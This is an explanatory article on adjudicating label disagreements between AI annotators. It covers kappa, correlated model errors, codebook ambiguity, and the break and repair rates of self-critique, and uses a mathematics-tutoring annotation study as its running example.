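# Using model self-critique to adjudicate disagreements between AI annotators

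## What it means for AI annotators to disagree, and the ways to settle it

Annotation is the assignment of labels to items, usually texts or images, so that people can count the items, train a model on them or test a model against them. Trained students, subject experts and crowd workers have traditionally done this work. Large language models now do it too, in computer science, medicine, psychology and social science. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) call a model in this role an "LLM-as-an-annotator" in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They treat the better-known "LLM-as-a-judge", a model that grades other models' output, as a special case.

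An AI annotator is a language model that labels items by following a codebook, a set of written instructions that defines each label and gives the rules for applying it. Researchers often run two AI annotators over the same items as a check, much as they would hire two human coders, and find that some of the labels differ. How many differ depends heavily on the task. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted descriptions of laboratory tests and agreed almost perfectly. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether the paper authors' replies supported each of 800 claims from peer reviews, and the two models gave the same label to only 60.0% of the claims.

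### One utterance, two labels

Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, worked with 1,881 utterances from 30 online mathematics tutoring sessions. Their codebook has eleven "tutor moves", and each tutor utterance gets exactly one. One of their hard cases is a tutor's "What next?", where the right label depends on the preceding turns. It seems to match Prompting almost perfectly, since the codebook defines that as an open or leading question that advances the problem-solving and gives "What's your next step?" as an example. But if the tutor has just split an equation into steps and the student has finished one of them, "What next?" is arguably part of Scaffolding, which is structured support that breaks a task into subgoals or offers ordered guidance. It could even be Probing Student Thinking, where the tutor asks the student to explain the reasoning.

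Suppose one model labels "What next?" as Prompting and another labels it as Scaffolding. "What next?" is then a contested item, one that two annotators labeled differently. Each model can also write a rationale, the reasons for its label. Here the first model would probably mention the open question and the second the sequence of steps, and both rationales would read well. Adjudication is any procedure that picks the final label.

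Checking whether adjudication picked correctly requires a reference label, which counts as correct when accuracy is measured. People usually set this label, and the measured accuracy depends on how they do it. In the tutoring project, one researcher labelled the transcripts by hand, and the team compared those labels with Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The two disagreed on 501 utterances. An outside reviewer settled these without knowing which label came from the human, and sided with Gemini 53.23% of the time. Where the human and Gemini agreed, their label stood without further review, so any mistake they shared went into the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the three annotators under test, alongside GPT-5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. This could have biased the reference in its favour, though Ahtisham and colleagues point out that it did not substantially outperform the other two.

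Purely human reference labels also have problems. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, apply a 72-code codebook to teachers' messages to an AI platform. An education researcher then compared pairs of codings without knowing which annotator had produced them. When the researcher preferred one coding in a human-model pair, it was the human's 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Another judge might have chosen differently, but the result makes it hard to treat every departure from a human label as a model error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) lists three possibilities when the two differ: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the codebook allow both readings. Any accuracy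 figure therefore measures agreement with one particular set of reference labels.

### Where a wrong label does damage

A model trained on wrong labels learns the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and earns a reward if its answer matches the stored one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose stored answers were all wrong, and it scored 8–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained on clean answers. The loss was 1.5% when one stored answer in ten was wrong. Ordinary human mistakes also did harm. The researchers corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset of database queries, and training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

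*Rate or Fate?* (2026) raises the further worry that errors in AI labels can be systematic rather than random. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of items. But an annotator that files every "What next?" under Scaffolding makes the same error every time, and a model trained on its labels cannot distinguish that error from the rule.

Evaluations measure systems against labels, so errors in the labels can distort the results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models as judges of other models and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it shared that answer. How much such errors matter depends on what the labels are used for. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 grade how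 relevant legal documents were to search queries, and all three graded too generously. Yet ranking 15 search systems by those grades often gave nearly the same order as human grades did, at least on measures that reward a system for placing relevant documents near the top. The order was less reliable on plain precision.

Social scientists use labels in regressions, where a modest error rate can reverse a finding. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. The largest models tested, with 70 billion parameters or more, led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missed effects were more common than false positives. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably do better, but even highly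 accurate annotators led to wrong conclusions, especially when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance.

### What agreement measures

The usual statistic for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, their agreement corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Pr(a) is the share of items on which the annotators agree. Pr(e) is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at its usual rates without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

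Take 100 tutor utterances and a codebook with only two labels. The numbers are invented.

| | B: Prompting | B: Scaffolding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Prompting | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| A: Scaffolding | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A and B agree on 90 utterances, so Pr(a) = 0.90. Each uses Prompting 55% of the time, so by chance both would choose Prompting on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the utterances and Scaffolding on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Adding these gives Pr(e) = 0.505, so kappa = (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.80. This is at the top of the "substantial" band (0.61–0.80) on the conventional scale.

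Suppose reference labels show that 30 of the 50 utterances both annotators called Prompting are really Scaffolding, and 5 of the 40 both called Scaffolding are really Prompting. Both annotators are then right on 55 of the 90 agreed items and wrong on 35. Since there are only two labels, one annotator must be right on each of the ten contested items; say A is right on six and B on four. A's accuracy is 61% and B's is 59%, but kappa is still 0.80 because its formula doesn't use reference labels. An adjudicator that got all ten contested items right would raise accuracy only to 65%, because the annotators agree on the other 35 errors and nobody has a reason to reopen those items.

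Fernandes and colleagues created six AI annotators for the Brazilian legal documents by running three models with two prompts each. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the human experts. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, they scored 0.63 to 0.91 with each other and 0.32 to 0.53 with the experts. The 0.91 was between GPT-5-mini's labels under its two prompts. The models all tended towards "relevant". With the simpler prompt, for example, GPT-5-mini labelled 215 of 812 query–document pairs irrelevant, while the reference labels had 513.

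Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

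Kappa can also be very low when annotators agree on nearly everything. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of 0.067, because almost every item belonged to one class. Two annotators who each give the most common label to 96% of items will agree on about 92% by chance, and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance.

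### The ways to settle a contested item

Two annotators cannot produce a majority. Each has one vote, so the count is always one against one, and something else has to break the tie. These are the main candidates:

- Drop the item and keep only those on which the labels match. The set that remains is smaller and probably easier: in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), the accuracy of labels from GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell as disagreement among the three rose.
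- Keep the label of whichever annotator did better on a sample with reference labels.
- Ask for a self-critique, a second call in which the model examines its own label against the codebook and keeps or revises it. When a different model does the examining, this is a cross-check.
- Show the annotator the rival label and let it reconsider. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes one version, in which each model received its own label and those of three others in shuffled order; the danger is sycophantic revision, a change made only because someone disagreed.
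- Use side-by-side judging, a fresh call in which a model sees both labels at once and chooses between them.
- Let the annotators discuss. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), two AI coders talk through each conflict and, if they reach agreement, write a new labelling rule for similar cases.
- Call a third model, but only for the contested items. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) gives this job to GPT-6 Astra, which checks the competing labels against the source papers.
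- Ask a human, ideally one who cannot tell which model gave which label.

A human settled all 320 contested peer-review claims, upholding GPT-5-mini on 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42.5%. Both models were wrong on the remaining 8.1%. Always keeping the label from GPT-5-mini, the better annotator, would therefore have been right on slightly under half of the contested claims. Any method limited to choosing between the two models' labels could have been right on at most 91.9%.

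A third vote guarantees a majority only when there are two possible labels. With more, the third model may choose a label that neither of the others chose. *ReviewMap* (2026) takes votes from Qwen 3.5, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4, and breaks ties on a comment's main label by taking the choice of the first model in a fixed order, which is not evidence about the comment. Unlike a vote, an adjudicator that re-reads the source can propose its own answer. In the more complex of two opinion-extraction tasks in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026), 33% of a model adjudicator's outputs contained an element that no annotator had suggested. A new answer can help when both labels are wrong, but it may also replace a correct one.

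Some teams combine these methods. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a third model used the codebook to settle disagreements between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results. The team that used GPT-6 Astra had people validate every final label, including 217 sets of labels on which the first two annotators had agreed from the start. Checking every label is expensive, but it is the only step described here that could catch the 35 shared errors in the worked example.

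Self-critique is attractive because it requires no third model, labelled sample or person. But it also adds no new evidence, since the same model reads the same utterance under the same codebook. Suppose one annotator labels "What next?" as Scaffolding and another labels it as Prompting. When the first annotator rechecks its label, it may keep Scaffolding or switch to a third label, such as Probing Student Thinking, and the item stays contested. If it switches to Prompting, the annotators agree, kappa rises and the item leaves the list of problems, whether or not Prompting is correct. Accuracy rises only if rechecking corrects more labels than it makes wrong. Agreement alone can't show whether that has happened, so the question for every method that relies on revision is whether it corrects labels or mainly makes the annotators more confident and more alike.

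## Sorting disagreements before trying to settle them

Whether a recheck corrects a label depends a good deal on why the annotators disagreed. Four causes are common: one annotator slipped, the codebook is unclear, the item is ambiguous, or the annotators lacked context. Self-critique is well suited only to correcting slips.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, drew up a similar list from 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They add subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's values, and identity, where the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as a model standing in for people whose preferences the project is meant to measure. They argue that these problems can look identical in the labels but need different fixes. They cite a study of annotation managers who blamed workers for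 low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from the instructions or the data.

### What a critique can fix

An annotator has made a slip if, for example, it ignored the preceding turns when it labelled "What next?", although under the codebook those turns decide between Prompting and Scaffolding. A second look has a fair chance of finding the mistake because the rule and the turns are both in the prompt. *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rationale in which DeepSeek-R1-32B reconsiders a label in this way while coding tutoring dialogue: "This could be instruction, but wait it's the student speaking".

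Suppose the codebook has no rule for questions that come in the middle of a sequence of steps. The annotator won't find the answer by rereading it, and any revision the annotator makes is a guess about what the codebook's writers wanted.

Some items stay ambiguous even under a clear rule. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The text praises a "productive and successful year", and the statement is that success requires productivity. Whether that follows depends on how plausible the reader finds the link. A critique can change the label from one defensible reading to the other without correcting an error.

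Missing context is often the easiest cause of disagreement to remove. If an annotator's input is only "What next?", it doesn't show whether the tutor has just split up an equation, and critiquing the same two words won't reveal it. Tajik and colleagues gave their agents one segment of dialogue at a time, and suspect that this contributed to the disagreements. One agent labeled "All right, we got two" as Encouragement, and the other labeled it as Instruction. Adding the surrounding turns is worth trying before any adjudication.

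*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes a coarser distinction, between ambiguity inherent in the task and random errors by the model. It treats the ambiguity as largely unavoidable and the errors as reducible through better training or settings. This seems too pessimistic about the ambiguity, since some of it can come from an unclear codebook, which people can rewrite.

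### Telling the causes apart

One inexpensive test is to run each annotator several times on the contested items. If an annotator's label changes between runs, it was probably a slip or the choice was close. If each annotator repeats its own label and the two still disagree, a difference in how they apply the codebook is more likely. Researchers who study human annotation call this kind of consistency test-retest reliability, and they rarely measure it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive did so.

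Stability across runs can mislead, though. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under twelve versions of the task. Median agreement, on two variants of kappa, was 0.91 between runs of the same version and 0.76 between versions. An annotator can therefore give the same label on every run even when that label depends on how the question is worded. Nakamura and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model can signal ambiguity, but that some models' runs are more informative than others'. For most models, they also found that small changes to the prompt shifted labels more on texts that humans disagreed about. It makes sense to vary the prompt as well as repeat it.

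A larger change to the question can change which items look ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two ways, by scoring each response separately and by choosing the better of the two. The two formats produced large disagreements on mostly different items, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete. So an item may be ambiguous only for a particular question, and rephrasing the question might settle the disagreement.

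Disagreements that cluster on particular labels suggest a problem with the codebook. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* scores each label by the average disagreement on the utterances that received it, giving more weight to utterances where more models chose the label. With only two annotators, the score is the share of a label's uses that fall on contested items. If two models use Scaffolding 400 times between them, and 160 of those uses are on contested items, Scaffolding scores 0.40. A high score tends to identify labels that models apply less accurately, though it doesn't show which model is wrong. In the paper's 30-label tutoring codebook, the ten most disputed labels had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken uses of a label) of 0.295, against 0.660 for the ten least disputed.

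The annotators' rationales can also help sort disagreements. Tajik and colleagues had two DeepSeek-R1-32B agents with different assigned personalities code the same dialogue, and measured how similar their reasoning was. In 28% of 9,746 comparisons, the agents differed in both label and reasoning. In 3%, they gave different labels for similar reasons, which Tajik and colleagues interpret as a fuzzy boundary in the codebook. The similarity score is crude, since even the differing rationales averaged 0.86 out of 1, so it is probably better to check which rules the rationales cite. Two rationales that apply different rules to the same words suggest a gap in the codebook, while a rationale that gets a fact about the text wrong suggests an annotator's mistake. However, a rationale may not reflect how the model arrived at its label.

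Some projects build a rough version of this sorting into their procedure. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus to mark mistakes in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Two people labelled the items on which the models disagreed slightly, and a third broke ties. When the models disagreed a lot, the team first checked the quality of the item itself and discarded it if the reasoning was poor or the steps were badly divided, faults that critique could not have fixed.

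### What adjudication can gain

Suppose two annotators each label 10,000 items with one of two labels, and each is right on 85% of them. Their results break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 7,800 | 700 | 8,500 |
| A wrong | 700 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

There are 1,400 contested items. If an adjudicator is right on a share *s* of them, the final accuracy is

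accuracy = 78% + 14% × *s*

Settling the contested items by coin flip gets half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 85%, the same as either annotator alone. Perfect adjudication gives 92%, and the remaining 8% are errors that the annotators share. To reach even 90%, the adjudicator has to be right on about 86% of the contested items, which are likely to be harder than average.

If the annotators' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of items, or 225, and the ceiling would be 97.75%. They would also disagree on more items, 2,550 instead of 1,400. A short list of disagreements can therefore be a bad sign, because at a fixed accuracy it means the annotators share more of their errors.

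The correlation between two annotators' errors measures how far they are from independence. If both have error rate *e*, it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*))

which in the example is (0.08 − 0.0225) / 0.1275, or about 0.45. This is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the annotators in the example would share about 940 errors, and the ceiling would be roughly 90.6%.

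In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a lower average, 0.39, among nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 natural language inference items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### Why models share errors

Models learn from overlapping data and go through similar training, so we can expect them to pick up similar habits. For example, in Kohli's results, about half of the wrong labels on the items that every model got wrong were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. Two annotators with the same bias will agree on many of the items where it misleads them.

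Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. But models from different companies can also share many errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among models in Google's Gemini family (0.40).

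Some items may be hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models changed only from 0.465 to 0.467. However, they measured difficulty by how well small open-weight models did, and different items may be hard for leading models.

Wrong reference labels could also produce the pattern, because every model that gives the right answer would appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues tested this on their small models by flipping up to 10% of the reference labels, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. This result is less reassuring for models with 92% accuracy, since a few per cent of wrong labels could account for a large part of their recorded errors.

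Pairing a strong model with a weak one does make errors more independent: the error correlation between leading and small open-weight models was only 0.07. But the small models averaged 66% accuracy and the leading ones 89%. With those accuracies, a mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of items, and the stronger model would be right in roughly four-fifths of those cases. The best achievable accuracy is higher, but an adjudicator would have to be very good to beat simply keeping the stronger model's label.

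### When neither label is right

With more than two labels, two annotators can choose different wrong labels for the same item. In the multiple-choice tests by Kim and colleagues, two models gave different wrong answers on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. If the same rate applied to the 800 items that both annotators got wrong in the example, 320 of them would show up as disagreements. The contested list would grow to 1,720 items, and neither label would be right on 19% of them.

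An adjudicator that must choose one of the two labels still can't exceed 92%. If it can also answer "neither" and supply its own label, the maximum is 95.2%. The benefit depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which leaves far fewer disagreements where both labels are wrong.

Having the right answer among the candidates is of limited use without a way to recognise it. On the same benchmark, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the ceiling for any method that chooses among their answers. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

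### Texts that divide experts too

All these ceilings depend on each item having one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues give reason to doubt this for many contested items. They took 14 political science studies, chose one yes-or-no concept from each, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, and sampled 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and three PhD students labelled the texts independently using the same codebooks. The models disagreed with each other far more on the texts where the students disagreed.

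The students were the study's authors, so the team also recruited two specialists for a study of climate and security and three for one on fiscal policy. Each specialist labelled 20 texts, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% on the texts where the models agreed least, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between the two labels at random.

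The sample is small, with at most forty pairwise comparisons behind each percentage, but it suggests a more cautious reading of the running example. If one expert set the reference labels and another adjudicated the 1,400 contested items, matching the first on 60% of them, measured accuracy would be 78% + 14% × 0.6 = 86.4%. Ordinary disagreements between two models are probably easier to settle than those in the study, because Nakamura and colleagues selected the texts that most divided thirteen models. Still, part of the gap between 85% and 92% may come from items whose reference label is itself close to random.

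Expert disagreement alone doesn't prove ambiguity, since experts also disagree on hard questions that have definite answers. It is stronger evidence if agreement rises when the codebook is clarified. In one study, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three students, on a scale similar to kappa, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also came closer to the students, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. Unclear rules had therefore caused much of the apparent error, at least for the capable annotators.

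### Spending expert time on the codebook

If the rules are at fault, an expert who corrects a rule fixes the labels for all similar items, not just the one in dispute. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested several ways of doing this. Six models labelled 6,595 tutoring utterances with an early codebook, and the researchers selected cases where they disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the codebook with different kinds of help from two education experts. The same six models applied each version to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled.

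| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% |
| Model's revisions, checked and edited by experts | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons on contested items | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The model-only result matters most for self-critique. GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions didn't raise accuracy, even though it received the disputed utterances along with every model's label and rationale. It had no information about which side of a boundary the experts would put a case on. Asking experts to edit its proposals helped little. Having each expert label 60 contested utterances and explain the choices, without seeing the models' answers, worked best and took just under three hours per expert.

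The result is good evidence that once people know what they mean by a label, explaining contested cases is an efficient way to get that meaning into the codebook. It does not show that three hours can replace six months. The same two experts had already finished the six-month project, which they estimated took about 300 hours of work each, and their earlier decisions supplied the reference labels. In the three hours, they drew on an understanding they had spent months building. The result also comes from a single project.

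Other teams look for unclear rules before the main labelling starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot of about 50 items, followed by questions and revised guidelines, so that later disagreements would mostly reflect real boundary cases. Existing rules and labels may also need correcting. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), the researchers reviewed where the model and the human coders differed and, as a result, tightened the human coding rules and corrected some of the reference labels.

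### When to keep both labels

Some disagreements should remain after all of this. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish tasks by how much they depend on the annotator. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one answer, so any disagreement is noise. Identifying sexist language draws on people's experience and beliefs, so the spread of answers is part of what the researcher wants to know. Classifying images falls in between, because good guidelines help but some pictures can be seen in two ways.

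Forcing agreement on such tasks can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would agree with.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods that model disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, such as differences between groups of people, which a model can learn. AI annotators are a poor substitute for people in capturing these group differences, because two models that disagree about whether a joke is sexist don't represent two groups of readers. Their disagreement may be a good reason to ask people, but keeping both models' labels doesn't preserve a human difference of opinion.

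In practice, though, many uses need one label. A benchmark has to mark an answer right or wrong, and a verifiable reward needs a stored answer to compare outputs against. Harvey and colleagues interviewed several researchers who believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for each. In such cases, one can pick a label and record that it was contested, or drop the item.

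When the goal is a count or an average, it is better to calculate the result twice, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, once with every ambiguous item labelled "no" and once with every one labelled "yes". Suppose people review the 1,400 contested items in the running example and find 400 ambiguous, and 3,000 of the other 9,600 items are labelled "yes". The share of "yes" items is then between 30% and 34%. Treating all 1,400 as ambiguous would widen the range to 14 percentage points, which may be too wide to be useful. In its basic form, the method also assumes that the labels on unambiguous items are correct. The 800 errors that the annotators share would break that assumption, and the true share could lie outside the range.

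## Asking an annotator to check its own label

When two AI annotators label an item differently and the project needs a single label, the easiest thing to try is self-critique, in which an annotator checks its own label. The annotator sees the item and the codebook again, along with its earlier label and usually the rationale it wrote. It isn't shown the other label or told that one exists. In a cross-check, a different model receives the same material.

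### Early hopes and a setback

Two methods made self-critique popular. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers become training data. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, involves no training. A model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it, sometimes over several rounds. Such methods worked well for style and safety, where a model can often detect faults in a finished text.

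Questions with definite answers turned out to be harder. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, with no outside help. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems nudges it towards one of them. Neighbouring labels in a codebook also often look relevant to the same item.

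Some earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests, but their methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions. Stopping as soon as the answer is right prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it requires already having the correct answers, which would make an annotator unnecessary.

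### Repairs and breaks

Any revision step can make wrong labels right and right labels wrong, and a single accuracy figure hides both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the two effects separately. Let *a* be the share of labels that are right before the check, *b* the break rate (the share of right labels that the check makes wrong) and *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong labels that it makes right). Then a share *a*(1 − *b*) of all labels starts right and stays right, and a share (1 − *a*)*r* starts wrong and becomes right. Adding them gives

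new accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Yang and colleagues call 1 − *b* the "confidence level" and *r* the "critique score". Their confidence level is the share of right answers that the model keeps after checking them, not a measure of how sure the model sounds.

GPT-4 Turbo's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, show why both rates matter. Its initial accuracy was 84.3%. When it checked its answers, it corrected 49.6% of the wrong ones but changed 11.6% of the right ones to wrong. The corrections added 7.8 percentage points (0.157 × 0.496) and the new errors subtracted 9.8 (0.843 × 0.116), so accuracy fell to 82.3%.

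For accuracy to rise, (1 − *a*)*r* has to be larger than *ab*, which means

*r* > *b* × *a* / (1 − *a*)

The multiplier *a*/(1 − *a*) grows quickly with accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a check that makes more than about 5.3% of the correct labels wrong lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

This is a good reason to recheck only the contested items. In the earlier example, two annotators are each right on 85% of 10,000 items and disagree on 1,400. Suppose a check repairs 30% of wrong labels and breaks 10% of right ones. If one annotator rechecks everything, it keeps 7,650 of its 8,500 right labels and repairs 450 of its 1,500 wrong ones, so its accuracy drops to 81%. But it was right on only half of the contested items. Rechecking just those raises its right labels among them from 700 to 840 and its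 overall accuracy to 86.4%. With *a* at 50% the multiplier is 1, so any repair rate above the break rate helps. The example assumes the same two rates on every kind of item. Contested items are probably harder, so a project should measure the rates on them directly.

If both annotators recheck their labels without seeing each other's, and only two labels are possible, they come to agree when exactly one of them switches. At the same rates, and if the two checks are independent, they converge on the right label for 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of contested items and on the wrong one for 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, so about four in five of the new agreements are right. If both rates were 30%, the annotators would come to agree on 42% of contested items, but half of those agreements would be wrong, so kappa would rise without any gain in accuracy.

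### Checking again and again

A project might be tempted to repeat the check until the labels stop changing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out where this leads if the two rates stay constant. Accuracy stops moving when breaks and repairs balance, so that *ab* = (1 − *a*)*r*. Solving for *a* gives the limit

*a* = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

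Each round of rechecking multiplies the gap between the annotator's accuracy and the limit by 1 − *b* − *r*. With a repair rate *r* of 30% and a break rate *b* of 10%, the limit is 75% and the factor is 0.6. Over three rounds, an annotator that starts at 50% goes to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, while one that starts at 85% goes to 81%, 78.6% and 77.2%. Rechecking improves accuracy only if the annotator starts below the limit.

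The 2025 paper measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions fitted closely for models including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. Each round showed the model only its latest answer, which makes constant rates more plausible than they would be in a long conversation. Constant rates are still an approximation, since errors that survive several checks are likely to be harder to correct. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on mathematics did not move steadily toward a limit. It fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%, although that rise was only four answers out of 200.

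Changing the wording of the request mostly trades one rate for the other. In their 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct. On a set of yes-or-no questions, where it started at 62.3%, the rates and the accuracy they imply were as follows:

| Prompt | Break rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% | 68% |
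| Stresses confidence in right answers | 3.9% | 8.9% | 63.2% | 70% |
| Asks the model to find errors | 45.4% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 58% |

When prompted to find errors, the model did only a little better than a coin flip, which would correct half of the wrong answers and make half of the right ones wrong.

A project has to store each item's label from before and after the check, because overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate how often the check breaks right labels and repairs wrong ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200, which could mean eight breaks and no repairs, or 17 breaks and nine repairs, as Reitich shows. The project should also separate changes of label from changes of format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that a model called Hy3 gained eight points on mathematics problems from a second pass, but changed none of its answers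 on the problems where both answers were readable. The whole gain came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read the first time.

### A large gain on tutoring labels

The tutoring project behind the "What next?" example produced the most encouraging result for annotation. Ahtisham and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label the 1,881 utterances, each with a short justification. Each model then reviewed its own labels against the codebook's definitions and examples, and also reviewed the other two models' labels. Average kappa with the reference labels was 0.32 before any review, 0.64 after self-critique and 0.44 after cross-checks.

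Self-critique helped most with moves that depend on the tutor's intention. Agreement on Prompting, Revoicing (restating the student's idea) and Probing Student Thinking was often below 0.20 before the self-check, and agreement on Prompting and Revoicing was still only slight to moderate afterwards. Agreement on Giving Praise and Emotional Support, which are easier to recognise from the words alone, was already above 0.60 and had less room to improve.

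The results of cross-checks depended on which model checked which. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while GPT-5 often made Gemini's worse. The paper is less clear about Claude checking GPT-5, reporting both lower agreement on several moves and consistent gains on moves that involve reasoning. Ahtisham and colleagues attribute the differences to how strictly each model interprets the codebook.

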